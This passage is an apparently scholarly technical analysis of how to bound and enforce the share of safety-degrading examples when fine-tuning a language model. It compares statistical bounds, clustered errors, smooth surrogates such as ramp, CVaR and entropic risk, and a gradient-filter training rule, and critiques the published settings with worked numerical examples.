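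Bowyer and colleagues find the exact bound too wide in practice. They prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays sensible at zero violations. This preference is debatable for a safety limit. A one-sided Wilson bound would confirm the 5% limit after 52 clean examples instead of 59, but a model with a true share of 5% produces 52 clean examples 6.9% of the time. It seems worth testing seven more examples to keep that risk below the stated 5%.

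The separate constraints on each category of harm require an even larger margin below the limit. In the earlier example with 200 self-harm prompts, the constraint tolerates 10 violations, but the exact bound is within the 5% limit only if there are four or fewer. A model with a true share of 2.5% would have four or fewer violations only 44% of the time.

Testing many categories also makes it more likely that at least one bound is wrong. With 14 categories, the number in BeaverTails, and 95% confidence for each, that probability could reach 51% if the errors were independent. Dividing the 5% error probability by 14 restores an overall confidence of 95%, but each category then needs 110 clean examples instead of 59.

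### Estimating the quantile instead

The chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on a quantile, so a developer can estimate the (1 − α)-quantile of Δ and compare it with τ. The usual estimate is the value in the sorted sample at position (1 − α)n, rounded up (the 4,750th of 5,000 in the earlier example). Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter start from this estimate in *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation*.

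This leads to the same decision as the empirical share but is measured in nats, so the developer learns how far the model is from the threshold. The exact test also gives a confidence bound with little extra work. A model passes the test when at most 224 degradations exceed τ, or equivalently when the 4,776th smallest degradation is at most τ, so the 4,776th smallest degradation is a 95% upper confidence bound on the true quantile.

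How useful the bound is depends on how closely the degradations are packed around the quantile. In large samples, the standard error of the estimated quantile is approximately

√(α(1 − α)/n) / f

where f is the density of Δ at the quantile, meaning the share of examples per nat. The numerator is the standard error of the share, and dividing by f converts it into nats. If 1% of the examples fall in each interval of 0.01 nats around the quantile, then f = 1 and the error is 0.003 nats. If the same 1% are spread over a whole nat, f = 0.01 and the error is 0.31 nats, three times the threshold of 0.1.

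The estimated quantile can jump when there are no examples near the quantile. The model from the first example improves 95% of prompts by 0.1 nats and worsens 5% by 1.9 nats, so a sample of 5,000 contains about 250 damaged prompts. The estimated quantile is −0.1 if the sample contains 250 or fewer damaged prompts and 1.9 if it contains more, and each outcome has a probability of about a half. Going from 250 to 251 damaged prompts changes the empirical share only from 5.00% to 5.02%. The pass-or-fail verdict flips with both methods, but the share makes it clear that the result was close.

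Peña-Ordieres and colleagues reduce the instability by smoothing. In place of a count in which each example is either above or below a given value, they let examples within a distance ε of it count partially. For the smoothed estimate of the share below that value, they cite a mean squared error that behaves like

β₁/n − β₂ε/n + β₃ε⁴

with constants β₁, β₂ and β₃ that are never negative. The middle term is the reduction in variance from smoothing, and the last is the bias it adds. The best ε therefore shrinks as the sample grows, and so does the relative benefit. Their analysis assumes a continuous distribution, which the two-group example doesn't have. No choice of ε can supply information about a region that contains no examples.

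### Several responses to one prompt

All the bounds so far assume independent examples, but safety datasets often violate this assumption by including several responses to the same prompt. The smaller release of BeaverTails, which Entesari and Fazlyab used, contains 30,207 prompt-response pairs but only 7,774 different prompts. Ji and colleagues report that 75.3% of these prompts have three responses, 20.7% have six and the rest have more than six.

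If fine-tuning makes a model more willing to answer a particular request, all the refusals to that request probably become less likely together. A second refusal to the same request then adds less information than a new prompt would. This effect is partly offset because the probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1. If the model switches from one wording of a refusal to another, the second wording gains the probability that the first loses.

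Suppose every prompt has m responses, and let r be the correlation between the violations of two responses to the same prompt. The number of violations for one prompt has variance

m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) r p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The first term is the variance if the responses were independent, and the second adds the correlation between responses for every ordered pair. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent examples that would be equally informative.

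With 5,000 pairs, m = 4 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the pairs give the same precision as 2,000 independent ones. The standard error at p = 5% rises from 0.31 to 0.49 percentage points. If r were 1, the effective sample size would equal the number of prompts, 1,250.

BeaverTails averages about four responses per prompt, but only 43% of the pairs are labeled safe, so a dataset restricted to safe answers should have fewer per prompt. With m = 2 and the same correlation, 5,000 pairs would be worth 3,333 independent pairs.

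The value r = 0.5 is also an assumption. Measurements on other tasks suggest that correlations of this order are realistic:

- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 with an average of 20 responses per prompt. Its 2,400 responses were worth 407 independent ones.
- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined repeated ratings of the same item by a language model. On one benchmark the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so that ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

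In both cases a model produced several outputs for one input, whereas the safe responses in a safety dataset are fixed texts with different wording. The correlation between these responses could well be lower, so a developer should estimate it from the data.

Each additional response to the same prompt adds less information than the one before. As m grows, the effective number of examples from one prompt approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.5 a single prompt never provides more information than two independent examples. Adding new prompts can increase the effective number of examples without limit.

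Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which need neither equal group sizes nor a separate estimate of r. For a prompt with m_c responses and k_c violations, calculate k_c − m_c p̂, the excess of violations over the expected number. The standard error is then

(1/n) √( sum over prompts of (k_c − m_c p̂)² )

If violations are concentrated on a few prompts, those prompts have large excesses, and squaring them raises the error.

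Miller applied clustered standard errors to three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The effective sample size falls with the square of this ratio, so more than nine DROP questions gave only as much information as one independent question.

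Clustered standard errors have the same weakness as ordinary ones when violations are rare. If there are no violations, every excess is zero, and so is the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, up to 100 in total, and found that clustered intervals contained the true value less often than they should. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage at every sample size.

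*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for evaluations, includes another method, which resamples whole groups of related answers to see how much the estimate varies. This method also fails when the sample contains no violations, because every resample then contains none either.

A developer could put the effective sample size into the exact binomial bound. With 2,000 effective examples and an observed share of 5%, the upper bound is 5.9% instead of 5.5%, and the highest passing count in 5,000 pairs drops from 224 to about 207. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that this is a rough approximation, because the design effect corrects only the variance, not the whole distribution. It recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the probability of a violation vary from prompt to prompt.

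The same work describes an evaluation with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Four prompts were flagged, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts flagged. But the published result doesn't include the number of flagged responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is what users experience.

The safest option for a safety dataset is to pick one response per prompt at random, before scoring any, and apply the exact bound to that sample. If the prompts are independent, the bound holds whatever the correlation between responses. It then applies to the share for a random prompt and a random one of its responses, so prompts with many responses no longer count for more. The sample is smaller, though. With four responses per prompt, 5,000 pairs leave 1,250 examples, while the design effect with r = 0.5 would give the full set an effective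 sample size of 2,000.

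## Smooth substitutes for counting violations

A developer can check a finished model by counting violations, but the count doesn't help train one. Each step of gradient descent needs a small change in the parameters that would lower the share of violations, and the count doesn't show which change would do that.

### Why the count has no useful gradient

With a threshold of 0.1 nats, a safety example adds 0 to the violation count if its degradation Δ is at most 0.1, and 1 if Δ is larger. A training step that raises Δ from 0.02 to 0.03, or from 3 to 4, doesn't change this contribution, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it jumps and has no derivative. The empirical share of violations averages these contributions over, say, 5,000 examples, so its gradient is also zero at almost every setting of the parameters, however many examples are violations.

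An unlimited supply of examples would smooth out the jumps, but the probability of a violation would still be nearly flat where it is close to 0 or 1. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues illustrate this with the toy problem of making x as large as possible while x² − 2 + ξ ≤ 0 holds with probability at least 1 − α, where ξ is a standard normal variable. At their starting point, x = 3, the probability that the condition holds is about one in a trillion, and small changes in x barely alter it. They ran Knitro, a standard optimisation program, on two equivalent forms of the problem. Knitro took six iterations when the constraint was written as a limit on a quantile, however wide a range they allowed for x. When the constraint was written as a probability, it took between 6 and 36 iterations, and with no bounds on x it stopped with a message that the problem appeared to have no solution.

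Fine-tuning also starts in a flat region. The model is identical to its reference at first, so every Δ is 0 and no example is near the threshold.

### Majorizers

Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with the average of a function φ that does have a slope. They require φ(z) to be at least 0 for every z and at least 1 for every z above 0, where z = Δ − τ is the amount by which an example exceeds the threshold. Such a function is a majorizer of the count, meaning that it is never below it. Training then enforces

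(1/n) Σ φ(Δᵢ − τ) ≤ α

The proof that this is enough takes two lines. Write 1{Δᵢ > τ} for the contribution of example i to the count. Then

1{Δᵢ > τ} ≤ φ(Δᵢ − τ) for every i, so

empirical share = (1/n) Σ 1{Δᵢ > τ} ≤ (1/n) Σ φ(Δᵢ − τ) ≤ α

A model can fail the surrogate constraint even when it has few enough violations, which is why optimisation researchers call such constraints conservative. The proof covers only the examples in the sum. Geng and Xie warn that when a planner computes CVaR (one of the surrogates below) from a sample, meeting the limit doesn't necessarily ensure that the true probability meets it too.

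Many functions qualify as majorizers. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, worked out which convex one is the least conservative. A continuous majorizer has to reach at least 1 at z = 0, so let φ equal exactly 1 there and let β be its slope at that point. A convex function never falls below its tangent, which gives φ(z) ≥ 1 + βz. It also can't be negative. So

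φ(z) ≥ max(1 + βz, 0)

and the right-hand side is itself a majorizer. No convex function with the same value and slope at the threshold comes closer to the count.

Entesari and Fazlyab use the ramp function max(1 + β(Δ − τ), 0) in their experiments, where Δ is the degradation and τ is the threshold. The function is zero up to Δ = τ − 1/β, then rises linearly and passes through 1 at Δ = τ.

A larger β makes the ramp track the count better below the threshold but worse above it, whereas Entesari and Fazlyab write that sharper majorizers track the count better. Below the threshold, the strip of acceptable degradations that contribute to the average is 1/β wide, so a larger β narrows it. Above the threshold, a larger β increases what each violation contributes, although each should count as 1. With τ = 0.1, an example that degrades by 2 nats contributes 20 if β = 10 and 191 if β = 100. Every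 convex majorizer has this problem, because its slope can't decrease past the threshold.

### The published setting and Markov's inequality

Entesari and Fazlyab's main experiments use τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05. The product βτ is exactly 1, so the constant terms in the ramp cancel:

max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) = max(10Δ, 0)

The ramp leaves zero at Δ = 0. An example contributes ten times its degradation if it has become worse, and nothing if it has improved. Dividing the constraint by 10 gives

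average of max(Δ, 0) ≤ 0.005 nats

So the constraint limits the mean positive degradation to 0.005 nats. The threshold of 0.1 no longer appears as a separate quantity. It comes back through Markov's inequality, which for a threshold τ says

P(Δ > τ) ≤ E[max(Δ, 0)] / τ

With 0.005 on top and 0.1 below, the right-hand side is 0.05, the tolerated share. (Geng and Xie's review in fact lists the ramp under the name "Markov bound".)

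The same limit of 0.005 nats appeared in the discussion of Proposition 2.1 as the mean limit strict enough to enforce the chance constraint when no example improves. The method as run sets every improvement to zero and then imposes that limit, so it bounds the average harm without letting gains offset it. This improves on an ordinary mean constraint. The earlier model, in which small gains cancel regressions of 1.9 nats on 5% of the examples, has a mean positive degradation of 0.095 nats, 19 times the limit. However, Entesari and Fazlyab present their approach as an alternative to controlling average risk, and in this setting it differs from average-risk control less than the chance constraint suggests.

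Like a tight mean limit, the constraint rejects a model that degrades every safety example by 0.01 nats, because the model's ramp average is 0.1, twice what the constraint allows.

For a dataset of 5,000 examples, the limit is 25 nats of total degradation. The chance constraint allows 250 violations, but the ramp allows nearly that many only if each one barely exceeds 0.1 nats and no other example gets worse. If the violations are 2 nats each, the ramp allows 12.

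In a smaller case, suppose fine-tuning leaves 19 of 20 safety examples unchanged and worsens one by 2 nats. The share of violations is 1/20, or 5%, so the model meets the chance constraint. But the worsened example contributes 1 + 10 × 1.9 = 20 to the ramp and the others contribute 0, so the average is 20/20 = 1.0, which is 20 times the limit of 0.05. The ramp constraint allows a total worsening of only 0.1 nats across the 20 examples, so it rules out even one violation.

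Whether this strictness is a fault depends on what the developer wants. Unlike a chance constraint, a ramp takes the severity of a violation into account, so someone who considers a 2-nat regression twenty times as bad as a 0.1-nat regression may prefer the ramp. But α is then no longer the maximum allowed violation rate. A developer who sets it to 5% will probably get a model with far fewer violations than that, and may lose task performance as a result.

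The published values also determine which examples influence training. The gradient of the constraint is

(1/n) Σ φ′(Δᵢ − τ) ∇Δᵢ

where φ′ is the slope of φ and ∇Δᵢ is the gradient of the degradation on example i. Entesari and Fazlyab say that common majorizers give the most weight to examples near or above the threshold. In their own setting, φ′ is 10 for every example that has become worse and 0 for every example that has improved. A response that degrades by 0.001 nats has the same weight as one that degrades by 5.

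The ramp's slope is undefined at its corner, Δ = 0, where every safety example starts, so the training code needs a convention for the slope at the first step. Squaring the ramp removes the corner, and Geng and Xie list this version as the "Chebyshev bound". With the same τ, β and α, it limits the average of max(Δ, 0)² to 0.0005. A uniform degradation of 0.01 nats satisfies this limit, which is stricter for single large regressions.

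### Settings that the reference model fails

A model identical to its reference always satisfies the chance constraint, but it doesn't always satisfy the surrogate. At Δ = 0 the ramp equals max(1 − βτ, 0) for every example, and this is at most α only if

βτ ≥ 1 − α

If βτ is smaller, training starts outside the feasible region and can enter it only by making the safe responses more likely than they were before fine-tuning.

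How much more likely follows from the fact that the ramp is never below the straight line 1 + β(Δ − τ). The average of the ramp is therefore at least 1 + β(mean Δ − τ), so the constraint implies

mean Δ ≤ τ − (1 − α)/β

This limit on the mean holds for any distribution of Δ, and a model that changes all examples by the same amount can reach it. Entesari and Fazlyab tried nine combinations of τ, α and β, varying one at a time. The table applies the formula to the six combinations with α = 0.05.

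| β | τ | Ramp average of the reference model (limit 0.05) | Highest mean Δ the constraint allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.095 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | −0.085 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.045 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.85 |

The reference model fails the constraint in four of the six combinations. It passes in the others, which use β = 10 and τ = 0.1 with different values of α. With β = 1, the mean loss on the safety data has to fall by 0.85 nats, which makes a typical safe response about 2.3 times as likely as before. In the four failing cases, the constraint therefore requires further safety training rather than just limiting regressions.

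A developer can avoid this by raising β whenever τ goes down. With τ = 0.05, β = 20 restores βτ = 1, and the reference model passes. This doesn't work when τ = 0, because βτ is then 0 for any β.

### CVaR as the ramp with the best slope

Nemirovski and Shapiro treat the slope as something to optimise instead of a fixed setting, and this turns the ramp into CVaR, the average degradation over the worst α share of examples. To see why, write t = τ − 1/β for the point where the ramp leaves zero. Dividing the ramp constraint by β gives

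E[max(Δ − t, 0)] ≤ α(τ − t)

Then divide by α and add t to both sides:

t + E[max(Δ − t, 0)]/α ≤ τ

The left-hand side is the expression whose minimum over t is CVaR(Δ), and each slope fixes one value of t. If the inequality holds for that value, it also holds for the minimum, so every ramp constraint with these τ and α implies CVaR(Δ) ≤ τ. Conversely, if CVaR(Δ) is below τ, some slope satisfies the ramp constraint. A limit on CVaR is therefore the most permissive constraint that any ramp can provide.

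The published setting uses t = 0, so a model that meets Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint on the whole safety dataset also degrades by at most 0.1 nats on average over its worst 5% of examples. This bound is stronger than the chance constraint they set out to enforce.

The minimum occurs when t is the (1 − α)-quantile of Δ. The published slope is therefore the best one if the 95% quantile is 0, as when fine-tuning damages a few examples and leaves the rest unchanged. It is too shallow if Δ rises slightly on most examples. The model that degrades everything by 0.01 nats has a CVaR of 0.01, well below 0.1, and passes under a ramp with β = 20. CVaR also solves the problem with the starting point, because the reference model has a CVaR of 0 and passes for every τ ≥ 0.

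Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, describe the average of the ramp under its best slope as roughly the share of worst outcomes whose average equals the threshold, and call it the buffered probability of exceedance. It is larger than the plain probability of exceeding the threshold because it also includes enough outcomes below the threshold to bring the group's average down to it. Requiring this buffered probability to be at most α is the same as requiring CVaR to be at most τ.

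The gap between the two shares measures how conservative even the best ramp is. For an exponential distribution, Norton and colleagues' formulas give a buffered share e (about 2.7) times the plain one at any threshold above the mean. A 5% limit on the buffered share would hold the true share of violations to 1.8%. The ratio is similar in a worked example from structural engineering, where *Buffered environmental contours* (2019) gives a failure probability of 4.8% and a buffered one of 12.1%. With a 5% limit, that structure would pass the plain test but fail the buffered one.

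The model with one regression of 2 nats among 20 examples still fails when the slope is optimised. Its ramp average is 1.0 for every β between 0 and 10 and higher for steeper slopes, because the mean degradation across all 20 examples is 2/20 = 0.1 nats. This equals the threshold, so the buffered share is 100%.

Nemirovski and Shapiro also liked this constraint because, when Δ is a convex function of the parameters, the constraint is convex in the parameters and t together, so standard methods can find the best solution efficiently. A language model's loss is not convex in its parameters, so this benefit doesn't apply. The guarantee that CVaR overestimates the quantile doesn't depend on convexity in the parameters, and a developer could still update t during training, for example by setting it to the current 95% quantile.

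### The exponential and entropic risk

The function exp(β(Δ − τ)) is also a majorizer, since it is always positive and exceeds 1 above the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab single it out as particularly useful because of its link with entropic risk, a measure from mathematical finance. To derive the link, start from

(1/n) Σ exp(β(Δᵢ − τ)) ≤ α

Take logarithms, divide by β and move τ to the right:

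(1/β) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(βΔᵢ)] ≤ τ − ln(1/α)/β

The left-hand side is the empirical entropic risk of the degradations, a kind of average that gives larger values more influence. It approaches the ordinary mean as β approaches 0, and the worst degradation as β grows. It is never below the mean.

At the threshold, the exponential has the same value and slope as the ramp with the same β, so by the tangent argument it is at least as high everywhere. Any model that passes the exponential constraint passes that ramp constraint as well. The starting condition is also harder to meet. The reference model has an exponential average of exp(−βτ), which is at most α only if

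βτ ≥ ln(1/α)

For α = 0.05, this requires βτ to be at least 3.0, three times the published value. With τ = 0.1, β = 10 and α = 0.05, the reference model scores 0.37 against a limit of 0.05. The right-hand side of the entropic constraint is −0.2, so the mean loss on the safety data would have to fall by at least 0.2 nats. A developer switching from the ramp to the exponential would have to raise β to at least 30.

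At such values, one bad example outweighs all the others. With β = 30, an example that degrades by 2 nats contributes e⁵⁷, or about 6 × 10²⁴. If it degrades by slightly more than 3 nats, its contribution exceeds the largest number that single-precision arithmetic can represent, though software can avoid this by working with logarithms. If 4,999 of 5,000 safety examples don't change, no value of β allows the remaining example to degrade by more than about 0.23 nats under the exponential constraint with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

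The exponential is popular in the older literature partly because its expected value can be easier to compute than the ramp's. Nemirovski and Shapiro consider problems in which the uncertain quantity is a sum of independent terms. The expected exponential of such a sum is a product of simple factors, which a planner can often calculate exactly, whereas they find it unclear how to compute the expected ramp efficiently. This advantage disappears on a finite safety dataset, where both are plain averages and equally easy to compute. The exponential still has the advantages of being smooth everywhere and giving much more weight to the worst regressions.

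### The smoothed quantile

Peña-Ordieres and colleagues take a different approach and put the limit on their smoothed estimate of the (1 − α)-quantile.

The unsmoothed estimate, the 4,750th smallest of 5,000 degradations, has the gradient of whichever example currently holds the 4,750th place. As the parameters change, different examples take that place, and the gradient jumps each time. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues show in a two-variable problem that these switches give the permitted region a boundary with many inward kinks, where an optimiser can get stuck.

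To smooth it, they let an example's contribution fall gradually from 1 to 0 as its degradation passes from ε below a value Q to ε above it. Call this contribution Γ(Δ − Q). The smoothed quantile is the Q that solves

(1/n) Σ Γ(Δᵢ − Q) = 1 − α

and the constraint is Q ≤ τ. Differentiating the equation gives the gradient of Q as a weighted average:

∇Q = Σ wᵢ ∇Δᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = |Γ′(Δᵢ − Q)|

Only examples within ε of the quantile have a positive weight. The weights add up to 1 after the division, so the gradient doesn't fade when violations are very rare or very common.

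Q is unique if (1 − α)n isn't a whole number. With 5,000 examples and α = 0.05, it equals 4,750, so if there is a gap in the data at that point, a range of values solves the equation. Leaving out one example makes Q unique again.

The table compares the surrogates in two hypothetical situations, both with τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05. In the first, fine-tuning randomly changes performance on all safety examples, so Δ follows a normal distribution with mean 0. For this situation, the table gives the largest standard deviation allowed by each constraint. In the second, fine-tuning worsens performance on one example out of 5,000 and does not change it on the others.

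| Constraint | Largest accepted standard deviation (nats) | Largest accepted single regression (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | 0.061 | no limit |
| Smoothed quantile, ε = 0.05 | 0.058 | no limit |
| CVaR | 0.048 | 25 |
| Exponential, β = 60 | 0.041 | 0.19 |
| Squared ramp, β = 10 | 0.032 | 1.6 |
| Ramp, β = 10 | 0.013 | 25 |

The smoothed quantile is closest to the count in both columns. The published ramp is by far the strictest about random changes, because it adds up the harmful half of them even when nearly all are tiny. At a standard deviation of 0.013 nats, a degradation of 0.1 would be almost eight standard deviations from the mean, so practically no example would count as a violation. CVaR is nearly four times as tolerant of random changes with the same limit on a single regression, which suggests that most of the ramp's strictness here comes from its fixed slope.

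Unlike with the majorizers, a model that violates the constraint can pass with the smoothed quantile. Suppose 6% of the examples degrade by 0.11 nats and the rest don't change. The true 95% quantile is 0.11, so the model fails. With ε = 0.05 and the smoothing function that Peña-Ordieres and colleagues use in their experiments, each degraded example counts as only 0.68 of a violation. The smoothed share is 4.1%, the smoothed quantile is 0.09, and the model passes.

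For many common distributions, smoothing instead overestimates the number of violations. If the density of Δ decreases steadily around the threshold, more examples lie just below it than just above, so smoothing adds more in partial violations below the threshold than it removes above. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues prove that, in this case, the probability of accepting a model that violates the constraint shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The result is for a fixed model, though, and training may not preserve the decreasing density it assumes. An optimiser that can improve task performance by letting degradations rise may push some of them up to the threshold, and the resulting cluster could look like the 6% in the example.

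Requiring Q ≤ τ − ε makes the method conservative for any distribution, because every example above τ then counts as a full violation. With ε = 0.05, this lowers the accepted standard deviation in the table from 0.058 to 0.024 nats. A smaller ε would lower it by less but leave fewer examples to determine the gradient.

Even with this correction, the smoothed quantile gives no weight to an example that has degraded by 2 nats when the quantile is near 0.1. Training can make examples this far above the quantile even worse without affecting the constraint, as long as they stay within the tolerated 5%. This matches the chance constraint, which limits how often violations occur, regardless of their severity. A ramp or an exponential keeps acting to reduce every violation, but it imposes a stricter constraint than the stated α.

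## Enforcing the constraint at each training step

A surrogate gives the constraint a usable gradient, but training must then reconcile two gradients, one that lowers the fine-tuning loss and one that lowers the surrogate. Entesari and Fazlyab do this with a gradient filter, which leaves the ordinary fine-tuning step unchanged if it satisfies the constraint and otherwise makes the smallest change that satisfies it.

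### The closest permitted direction

Let L be the fine-tuning loss, and let

g = (1/n) Σ φ(Δᵢ − τ) − α

be the surrogate average minus the tolerated share. The constraint is then g ≤ 0. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the parameters in the direction u = −∇L, in which the loss falls fastest. If they move in another direction d, g changes at the rate ∇g · d (multiply the two vectors component by component and add up). The filter permits only directions with

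∇g · d ≤ −κg

where κ is a positive number, the gain, that the developer chooses. While g is negative, it may rise, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. At g = 0 it may not rise at all, and if g is positive it has to fall. When g changes exactly as fast as the condition allows, it follows g(0)e^(−κt), which approaches zero from either side without crossing it. Control engineers use conditions of this form, under the name of control barrier functions, to keep machines within safe limits.

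Many directions meet the condition, and the filter uses the one closest to u:

minimise ½‖d − u‖² subject to ∇g · d ≤ −κg

If u itself qualifies, then d = u. Otherwise the solution lies where the condition holds with equality. The shortest way there runs along ∇g, because a sideways change adds length without altering ∇g · d. So d = u − λ∇g for some positive λ, and substituting this into ∇g · d = −κg gives the value of λ. One formula covers both cases:

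λ = max(∇g · u + κg, 0) / ‖∇g‖²

The correction −λ∇g amounts to extra training on the safety examples. The multiplier λ sets its overall size, and the surrogate's slope φ′ sets each example's share. The published ramp weights all worsened examples equally, whereas the exponential with β = 30 gives an example that has degraded by 0.2 nats about 400 times the weight of one that hasn't changed.

Multiplying g by a constant doesn't change the correction λ∇g, because the constant appears squared in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The published filter is therefore identical to one built directly on the limit derived earlier, which caps mean positive degradation at 0.005 nats.

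*Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (Allibhoy and Cortés, 2022), a direct precursor of the filter, poses the same closest-direction problem for any number of constraints and calls the resulting motion the safe gradient flow. It proves that, under some regularity conditions, parameters that start in the permitted region stay there while the objective keeps falling. The motion stops only at points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. These results hold for continuous motion with exact gradients.

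Fine-tuning takes discrete steps with estimated gradients. In Entesari and Fazlyab's Algorithm 1, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of fine-tuning examples and a small batch of safety examples.
2. Estimate ∇L on the fine-tuning batch, and g and ∇g on the safety batch.
3. Compute λ and the direction d = −∇L − λ∇g.
4. Change the parameters by ηd, where η is the learning rate.

### A two-dimensional example and the choice of κ

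Suppose a model has just two parameters and is exactly at the boundary, with g = 0. Fine-tuning points in the direction (1, 0), and the gradient of the constraint is (0.6, 0.8). Their product is 0.6, so the ordinary step would raise g. The gradient has length 1, so λ = 0.6, and the corrected direction is

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The dot product of this direction with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so g no longer rises. Progress on the task continues at 64% of the original rate. At the boundary, the fraction of progress kept is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the fine-tuning direction and the constraint gradient, and here cos θ = 0.6. If cos θ were 0.9, only 19% would remain, and if the two directions coincided, training would stop.

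Away from the boundary, the result depends on κ. Entesari and Fazlyab set it to 1/η, which makes κ = 100,000 for their learning rate of 0.00001. The effect is easiest to understand after multiplying the filter's condition by η:

g + ∇g · (ηd) ≤ 0

The left-hand side is the value that g would have after the step if g changed linearly. With κ = 1/η, the filter therefore changes the ordinary step only when this predicted value is above zero. It then moves the end point of the step to the nearest point where the predicted value is zero. The table shows the results for the two-parameter model with η = 0.1 and κ = 10.

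| g before the step | λ | Direction | Predicted g after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | (1, 0) | −0.04 |
| −0.03 | 0.3 | (0.82, −0.24) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.9 | (0.46, −0.72) | 0 |

For other values of κ, the filter allows predictions up to (1 − κη)g. If κη were 0.1, a step could use at most a tenth of the remaining slack and would have to remove at least a tenth of an existing violation. The published setting lets a single step use all the slack and requires it to remove the whole violation.

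Meeting that requirement can take a very large step. When g is positive, the part of the step that removes the violation has length g/‖∇g‖, regardless of the learning rate η. With β = 1 and τ = 0.1, for example, the mean safety loss must fall by 0.85 nats, and the first step would have to achieve the whole reduction.

### Curvature and finite steps

A linear prediction is reliable only for small steps. Suppose the permitted region is a disc of radius 1 and the parameters are on its edge. A step of length 0.08 along the tangent, which the linear condition allows, ends 1.003 from the centre, just outside the disc.

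The published ramp also introduces an error. Its slope is zero for safety examples that have not yet degraded, so the prediction leaves them out even though the step may damage them. At the first step, every example is at the ramp's corner, so the filter has no effect if the code sets the slope there to zero.

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, deal with curvature by adding a term to the condition. In the notation used here, with s for the change in the parameters, they require

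κηg + ∇g · s + ‖s‖²/(2η) ≤ 0

If the gradient of g changes at a rate of at most M, the true value of g after the step is at most g + ∇g · s + (M/2)‖s‖². When η is at most 1/M, the term added to the filter covers the curvature, and the new value is at most (1 − κη)g. This is never positive if g was not positive before the step and κη is at most 1. The paper's lemma requires κη to be strictly below 1, but the published κ is exactly at that limit, and the published filter lacks the added term.

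This protection slows progress on the task. In the two-dimensional example at g = 0, the closest direction that meets the stricter condition is about (0.29, −0.35), which reduces progress from 64% of the original rate to 29%.

A robust variant of the safe gradient flow comes with similar conditions. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) introduced this variant, which adds a function to the condition and reduces to the original flow when that function is zero. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a discrete-time version that keeps every iterate feasible if training starts from a feasible point and the step sizes are suitable.

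### Batches of ten

Even a perfect rule for finite steps requires g and its gradient, and Algorithm 1 estimates both from a batch. In the experiments, each batch has ten safety examples. If the true share of violations is 5%, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that a batch contains none. Otherwise, at least 10% of its safety examples are violations, which is twice the tolerated share.

For the published ramp, the constraint on a batch of ten simplifies to a limit of α nats, here 0.05, on the batch's total positive degradation. One example that has degraded by 2 nats puts the batch 1.95 nats over the limit, and because κ = 1/η, the filter computes a step that would remove the whole excess at once. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.2 lowers the excess only from 1.99 to 1.8 nats, which may be one reason the harmful score in Entesari and Fazlyab's tests hardly depended on α.

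The noise also biases the multiplier. Suppose 5% of all safety examples have degraded by 0.1 nats, so that each adds 1 to the ramp's sum, and the rest haven't changed. On the full dataset, g is 0. On a batch, g is −0.05 with probability 60%, 0.05 with probability 32%, and at least 0.15 otherwise. These values average zero, but the formula for λ keeps only the positive part of its numerator, so low values don't offset the corrections caused by high ones. The positive part of g averages 0.03. The filter therefore pushes towards safety even when there is no violation on the full dataset.

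The denominator adds an error in the other direction. A noisy gradient estimate is longer on average than the true gradient, because its mean squared length equals the true squared length plus the variance. This tends to make λ too small, and the two errors need not cancel.

In the 60% of batches without a degraded example, the estimated gradient is zero and the filter doesn't change the fine-tuning step, even if the step further worsens the model's responses to degraded examples elsewhere in the dataset. The damage may go unnoticed for some time. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples for 20 passes in batches of ten takes 2,000 steps, during which training draws 20,000 safety examples from a dataset of 5,000, so each one comes up about four times.

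### What the buffer ρ can do

Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the guarantee holds only for exact values of g and its gradient, and that sampling noise can lead to violations. They suggest adding a buffer ρ, a small positive number, to the batch estimate of g. The condition becomes

∇g · d ≤ −κ(g + ρ)

Since g is the surrogate average minus α, this is the same as training with a tolerated share of α − ρ. With α = 0.05, a buffer of ρ = 0.02 lowers the tolerated share from 5% to 3%. The buffer has to be smaller than α because the surrogate average can't be negative.

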